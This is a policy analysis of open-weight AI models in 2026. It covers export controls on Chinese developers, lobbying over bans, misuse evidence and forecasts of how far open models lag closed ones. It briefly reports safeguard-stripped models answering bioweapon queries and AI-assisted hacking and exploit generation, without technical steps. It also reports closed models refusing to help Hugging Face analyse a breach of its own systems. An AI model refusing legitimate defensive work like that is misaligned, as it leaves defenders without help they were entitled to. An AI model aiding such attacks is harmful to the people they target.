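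Blacklisting a developer affects its future models, by making chips harder to get, but not the weights it has already published. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025, and about six months later the company released GLM-4.5. This shows that a listed company can still release open models. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy* takes it as proof that the restrictions fail, but we can't tell from the release how much sooner GLM-4.5 would have come out, or how much better it would have been, without the listing.

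### Who pressed for and against

Uren cites an anonymous Axios source close to the administration who said, without naming any laboratory, that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Anthropic responded to suspicions about its own role by publishing a statement in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated such a ban.

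More than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), a letter against prohibiting open weights. The signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Hugging Face, but not Anthropic. Many of them sell chips, rent out servers or build products on free models, so they would lose money under a ban. Their arguments may still be right, but a regulator should ask for evidence beyond the number of signatures.

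The campaign seems to have worked, at least for a time. As far as public reports show, by early December the administration had neither banned the use of Chinese open models nor put Moonshot on the Entity List. Earlier, an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to the June article *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

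The measures Washington did take concerned chips, and they do not stop Americans from downloading Qwen models. Besides the November rule on overseas computing, the Commerce Department blacklisted Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, on 23 November, along with Megaspeed and six other companies in South-East Asia. Bloomberg's *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* quotes Alibaba's denial that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. BIS will by default refuse licences for Megaspeed and the companies linked to it, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

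### The evidence for restriction

People have already used open models in attacks. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-Coder to generate commands to run on infected machines. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to hackers working for Russian military intelligence. The next month, the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware that used gpt-oss, but the ransomware turned out to be a research prototype from New York University.

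Attackers also use closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets and that the company had banned the group's accounts. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, perhaps nobody would have known which model it used. Records of misuse therefore probably understate the share that involves open weights, and a short list of known open-weight cases is weak evidence that there are few.

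The argument about future misuse is stronger than the record of misuse so far. Uren expects that open models will soon be able to carry out the kind of attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face, and that someone will remove their safeguards. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked an open Chinese model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy uses this to illustrate the danger, but he does not report whether the answer would have worked, so the example is better evidence that the model will answer such requests than that it can give working instructions.

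Even the letter's signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after publishing them. This is a good reason to examine a model before publication, but not to ban it afterwards.

MacCarthy disagrees with the second half of that. He argues that most people get weights from Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. A ban would push dangerous models onto the dark web, where ordinary users wouldn't go. He compares a ban to gun control, which he says works even though some criminals keep guns. The comparison works fairly well for a model as large as C, but a compressed copy of Model A fits on a memory stick and would be much harder to contain.

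Chinese models may also put their honest users at risk. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, such as Tibet. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) refers to similar findings, and to tests in which Chinese models were far easier to hijack than American ones. Limits on government purchases make sense for this harm, since the agency that uses the model is also at risk. Checking the code might be cheaper, though, and would catch flaws from any model.

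### How Hugging Face used an open model in its defence

The best evidence against banning open releases comes from the July breach that frightened supporters of a ban. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their guardrails blocked the real attack commands and malicious code it had to send them. The company ran Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 on its own hardware instead.

Hugging Face's analysis agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline, extract the traces that identify the intruder, list the passwords and keys it had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. By the company's account, this took hours instead of days. Because Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, no sensitive data left them.

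Z.ai released GLM-5.2 only on 13 June, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026). If Washington had banned Chinese open models that month, Hugging Face would have had to use weaker open models or the closed ones that had refused. Z.ai was already on the Entity List, but Hugging Face could lawfully use its model because the listing restricts only what Z.ai can obtain.

This is a single case, reported by the victim, Hugging Face, whose business depends on hosting open models. GLM-5.2 would also help an intruder work with attack code, as CAISI's tests suggested. Developers of closed models could solve part of the problem by vetting defenders in advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their Daybreak and Glasswing programmes for leading security firms and researchers. But a company that discovers a break-in before it has applied for such access may not be able to wait for approval.

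The letter's signatories conclude more broadly that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei replied that broad access could just as easily favour attackers, especially in biology, where a capable model might help turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine takes years to make and distribute. The Hugging Face case supports the signatories' view on hacking, where the defender can use the same model within hours. It has no bearing on biology, where a regulator could reasonably be stricter.

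### What other users would lose

In August 2026, 60 per cent of American requests made through OpenRouter, which sends each request to a chosen model, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure comes from a November report by House Republicans and the House's China committee, which Uren (2026) discusses in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. The committees warn that it could drastically understate real use because it misses companies that run models privately. It could also overstate the open-weight share, since developers looking for cheap models are the most likely to use OpenRouter, while large customers often buy closed models directly.

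Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, told the committees that they choose Chinese models for performance, price, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. A ban on Chinese models would force these companies to pay more or to use American open models, which Uren considers worse. Closed developers would gain customers, but the ban would not affect hackers.

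Some users value open weights for reasons other than price. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) describes them as the only way an AI can truly belong to its user instead of to a company that sets the rules. The essay concedes that this ownership makes gatekeeping impossible, so criminals can have these AIs too.

Countries without leading laboratories have more at stake. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, 50 of which concern language models. Of the 40 that disclose how they built their models, 17 started from scratch, 19 used an existing open-weight model and four did both, so 23 depend at least partly on somebody else's weights, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. People who inspected the files of Rakuten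 AI 3.0, a Japanese model partly funded by the government, found that it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

If the United States restricted its open releases, such projects would move further towards China. Chinese restrictions would leave them short of suppliers, since Chinese laboratories provided nearly all the up-to-date open language models in July, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri, treats the October draft catalogue as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open weights, which would affect foreign governments and companies. MOFCOM's promise of automatic licensing makes that shift less certain, but even without a ban, a government that plans its public services around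 the next Qwen model needs Beijing to keep approving releases.

An essay in Lawfare compares this with the Chinese telecoms equipment that Ethiopia bought cheaply. Ethiopia then needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some control over it. The Centre for Future Generations likewise warns Europeans that adopting Chinese open models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. Open weights create a milder dependency than a telephone network, however. If China stopped publishing models, Rakuten could keep running the one it has and would lose only later models. It would have time to change supplier, perhaps to Mistral or Google, though it would have to adapt and test the new model.

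### Testing open and closed models alike

Several proposals would neither ban nor protect open-weight models as a category. Amodei wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He says testing would have to be global, and he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons risks out of self-interest.

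MacCarthy would also bar any model that fails its assessment from being sold or hosted in the United States. The ban would apply to domestic and foreign developers alike, and he wants it because it would give Washington something to bargain with in talks with Beijing. If both governments blocked the release of models with the same dangerous ability, a substitute would take much longer to appear than in the Model C example, since most of the likely publishers are Chinese.

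Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose tiers of openness, with risk assessment and demonstrated safety determining how openly a developer may release a model. All these schemes depend on measuring danger correctly. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), also from CNAS, warns that without reliable measurements some judgments will be wrong, and that an open model that passes a badly set threshold spreads worldwide. The faults that make tests understate a model's abilities are therefore a problem for regulators too.

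The letter's signatories prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". With open weights, the harm would be demonstrated only after the last chance to prevent it. Evidence from worst-case tests is a better standard, because a regulator can get it before the weights are published, without assuming that the model is dangerous.

Other proposals aim to make American open models better substitutes for Chinese ones. The House committees recommend a national programme that would give American developers of open models public computing power, shared tests, federal customers and legal access to leading American models for training. Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to resist that last part, which amounts to licensed distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving laboratories the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return,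 they would publish capable open models on a regular schedule after independent risk evaluations. The institute admits that the range of models both strong enough to beat Chinese ones and safe enough to publish may be narrow. These proposals would reduce American dependence on China but, apart from the evaluations, would do little about misuse.

### Models A, B and C

Suppose American developers are ready to publish all three models in January 2027 and officials are worried about hacking.

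| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable open models | Many | Probably several, including Kimi K3 | Perhaps none |
| Time a US restriction would buy | None | Probably none | 1 to 4 months |
| People it would stop | Almost nobody | Almost nobody | Attackers who can't wait or get a closed model to help |
| Main loss | Cheap private use | Business customers turn to Chinese models | Defenders lose a strong model unless they get early access |
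| Sensible response | Leave it alone | Test it, and publish the results | Test it, then delay it if it fails |

These answers would change if worst-case tests showed that Model A was as good at hacking as models the size of Model C. Delaying the smallest model could then be worth more than delaying the largest.

If Model C failed its tests, a temporary order would be better than a ban. Officials could hold the weights back for four months, give software makers and security teams access to the hosted model, and review the order as soon as a comparable open model appeared. Once such a model was available, the restriction would protect nobody, and Americans who wanted an open model that strong would have to download a foreign one.

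## Estimating which releases will come, and when

Officials who want to hold back a model like C have to guess when a comparable open model will appear. The usual method is to add the typical lag of open models to the release date of a closed one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). A lag of four to seven months would bring an open model of similar ability between January and April 2027. The four-to-seven-month range combines measurements of different things, nearly all made before the November chip rule.

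### How Epoch AI and AISI measure the lag

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones using its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which that model was level with the leading closed one. Epoch resampled its test results many times, recalculated the scores, and counted the models as level if the open one beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the samples. The lag averaged four months by this generous standard, and would have averaged six if Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score.

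The gap in points supports the longer figure. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI finds that the closed frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so the gap was nearly seven months of progress. The gap later narrowed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at 5 points on 1 September, or a little over four months.

AISI compared individual models on hacking alone. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as two closed models released four months earlier, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. In simulated networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The range of four to seven months spans the results of these two tests and is not a margin of error. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has far fewer networks than tasks. Through most of 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

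The two organisations also measure the lag differently. AISI counts the time from one model's release to another's, while Epoch averages the lag over every day, including days when open models have just caught up. Suppose closed models come out on 1 January and 1 April, and on 1 May an open model matches the January one but not the April one. Epoch's lag is four months on 30 April and one month on 1 May, because only the April model is still unmatched. The average over the whole period is well below four months, even though the January model took four months to match. Epoch's figure is therefore probably a little too short for predicting when an open model will match a particular closed one.

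### Why other measurements disagree

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, finds that open models mostly trail proprietary ones by two to six months at release, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. He uses a single version of an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, because changes between versions make old and new models hard to compare. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had come out.

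Open models look less far behind than they are on tests that developers can see in advance. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap, since the testers often use outside hosting companies that may run the models badly. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind on nine tests, two of which developers could not have trained on, according to a copy of its findings in *Caisi states open models lag behind the American frontier*.

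| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| HeadTopics, on Raschka's work | General ability, at each open release | Mostly 2 to 6 months |
| CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | General ability of DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
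| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The last row comes from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of findings, which dates the result to 16 October. Comparisons between countries give a different figure. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, but this comparison includes closed Chinese models and leaves out open American ones.

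### Testing the method on earlier closed models

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, so the method predicts that an open-weight model will match it between early June and early September. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June. AISI found it level with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, and CAISI found its hacking ability similar overall. But CAISI rated its general ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so Opus 4.6 was still ahead on that measure.

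Kimi K3 probably closed the rest of the gap in general ability on 27 July. Raschka's index puts it 95 days behind, which corresponds to 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The prediction for Opus 4.6 therefore held on general ability and on short hacking tasks.

The method predicts that an open-weight model will match GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, between July and October. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched it on Artificial Analysis's index 3.4 months after GPT-5.4's release. That was about three weeks before the predicted range began, though the index relies largely on public tests.

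The hardest releases to predict are open models that match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI has seen. Both date from April 2026, so an open match was due between August and November. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in June the AISI official Andrew Strait put open models five to seven months behind, and says they could soon gain similar abilities. In July, CAISI found Kimi K3 well below the strongest closed models. No public test by early December appears to have put a later open model level with them. AISI's warning that its measured lag did not predict whether open models would repeat these jumps now looks justified.

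### When an open model might match GPT-6 Astra

Adding four to seven months to 3 September puts an open model's match with Astra between 3 January and 3 April 2027. CAISI's longer estimate of eight months would put it in May. An open model may already be close on general ability, since Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only two days before Astra came out.

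Hacking matters more for decisions about publishing weights, because OpenAI rates Astra at its Critical level. An open model is less likely to match it early in the range. Epoch's most recent hacking lag is six to seven months, and Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's offensive skills. The reported chip delays would push a match back further:

**Estimated date = closed model's release + lag + expected delay**

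Moonshot reportedly fears that the November rule could delay its own releases by six months. A delay of that length would move the range to July to October 2027. Mid-2027 is therefore a better central guess for hacking than January, although a developer with enough chips could publish sooner.

Closed models will have improved by then. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, scores 62 on the current version of Artificial Analysis's index, against 57 for GPT-6 Astra and 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). By the same method, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra between mid-March and mid-June 2027, not counting any delay.

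### What would change the lag

Chips are the largest known source of delay, but they affect only some developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the real benchmark will be models trained entirely on Chinese chips. The delay caused by defences against distillation is harder to estimate. These defences slow the updates between flagship models, and one such update, K3.1 Pro, brought open models closest to the frontier this autumn.

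Safety reviews have added less time so far. Z.ai's review delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by about two weeks. China's draft licensing could add from a few days to nine weeks or more. But a model that crosses a capability threshold may never be released as open weights, and a company can keep a model closed for commercial reasons, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. The method assumes that a developer able to match the closed model will also want to publish its own model's weights.

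Better designs could shorten the lag. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that, in Moonshot's experiments, a technique later used in Kimi K3 matched a standard model with 20 per cent less training compute. On a fixed number of chips, that would cut a six-month training run to under five months. But Moonshot has published the technique, so closed developers can use it too, and only part of the saving would shorten the lag.

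New open developers shorten the lag behind the closed frontier only if they beat the best open model. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* reports that Amazon recently released its first open-weight model. HeadTopics lists an Amazon model, Ergo, as 175 days behind the closed frontier, so it gives American users another choice without shortening the lag. Nvidia or Meta could do more to shorten it, because the November rule doesn't limit their computing power. UA.News also quotes Counterpoint analyst Wei Sun, who doubts that open models will earn lasting revenue. If she is right, companies may stop paying to publish the most expensive ones.

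### What developers have said they will publish

Developers have reliably met the dates they announced for releasing weights, but they announce them only shortly beforehand. Moonshot gave eleven days' notice for Kimi K3's weights and Mistral just over three weeks' for Large 4, and both released on time. As of early December, none of the main developers appears to have announced a future release date for a larger open model.

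| Developer | Latest word on further open releases | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K4 around mid-2027 | An unnamed person's estimate, not a promise |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.4's weights after safety work, then GLM-5.5 | GLM-5.4 promised without a date; GLM-5.5 known from unnamed sources |
| Meta | Weights of Muse Spark 1.2 | Reported plan from August, no date |
| Nvidia | More models in its Nemotron family | Stated intention, no date |
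| Alibaba | Models of 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters | Planned, but its newest flagship is closed |
| DeepSeek | No announced successor to its V4 models | Nothing to date |
| Mistral | No announced successor to Large 4 | Nothing to date |
| Google, OpenAI | Both signed the July letter defending open weights | General support, no named model |

None of the releases OpenAI lists from late September to early November is an open-weight model. Z.ai co-founder Jie Tang says developers should open the most advanced abilities as widely as possible, according to HeadTopics. His statement is a more useful sign than a signature on a letter, because Z.ai has a record of publishing its flagship models, but it includes no date.

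Smaller multimodal models arrive so often that they hardly need forecasting. Around the beginning of December, Mistral released Clipstral, a 1.24-billion-parameter model for searching images, video and text, and IBM published several models that read document pages as images, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*. None of the plans in the table includes a promise to support more languages. Developers tend to announce such support on the day of release.

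### Forecasts that conflict

Experts disagreed about what Kimi K3 had shown. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that the gap had shrunk from six to nine months, a figure that was itself debated, to perhaps three to five. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute went further in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" (summarised in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). The blogger thezvi replied in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary ECI score lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, and that its practical performance was about what one would expect for its size. Later evidence mostly favours Lambert on general ability, though the lag in hacking has stayed longer.

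Forecasts for the next year differ more. HeadTopics' article suggests that the gap could keep narrowing as more companies speed up development, while Chan expects it to widen. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. At those rates, open models would close their 4.4-month lag in about 11 months, around the middle of 2027. That is unlikely, because the trend comes from the period before the November rule, and open developers who learn from closed models' answers would have less to copy as they caught up.

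Uren predicted in July that the "golden age" of highly capable open releases was coming to an end, because Washington wanted to protect American companies and Beijing would not long tolerate powerful models with removable safeguards. Since then, several large models have come out, and Washington has not banned them. But Alibaba has closed its flagship model, and other developers have added delays and licence conditions. Uren may be right about the very largest models and wrong about those one size down.

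### Events that would decide between them

The final Chinese catalogue is the first event to watch. GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, would exceed the draft's limit. If Z.ai got a licence within days and published the model after the catalogue took effect, Uren's forecast would look too gloomy. A refusal, or a wait of several months, would support it. If Z.ai published the weights before the catalogue took effect, the release would provide little evidence about licensing.

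American licensing decisions come next, once the grace period for existing data centres ends on 17 February 2027. BIS doesn't normally publish individual decisions, so outsiders may have to infer them from release dates. If Moonshot released Kimi K4 by April, it would probably have kept much of its computing power, and Chan's wider gap would be less likely. A release in the second half of 2027 would suggest the opposite, though engineering trouble could also cause that delay.

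The third event is an open model testing above a hacking threshold for the first time, and forecasters need to specify which threshold. On 29 October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per exploit. That may already put GLM-5.3 at the high-risk level in Meta's framework. However, the model could use the fixes to locate the flaws, which made the task much easier than finding unknown ones.

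OpenAI's Critical level requires a model to find unknown flaws by itself. If an independent test placed an open model at that level before April 2027, it would show that the four-to-seven-month lag had persisted through the jumps of 2026. The result would also give governments their strongest reason yet to restrict the next release.

### Models A, B and C

A forecaster who knows a developer's computing power can also estimate a release date from how long the work takes. Suppose pretraining starts on 1 January 2027 and is followed by two months of further training and testing. Model A is then released immediately, Model B after a month of hosted access, and Model C after two or three months of hosted access.

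| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer with 750 H100s | April 2027 | September 2028 | Autumn 2031 |
| Developer with enough chips to pretrain in 90 days or less | April 2027 or earlier | July 2027 | August or September 2027 |

No Chinese company would wait until 2031 for Model C, so the first row mainly shows which plans the chip limit rules out. Even with 20 per cent less training compute, pretraining Model C on those chips would take three and a half years.
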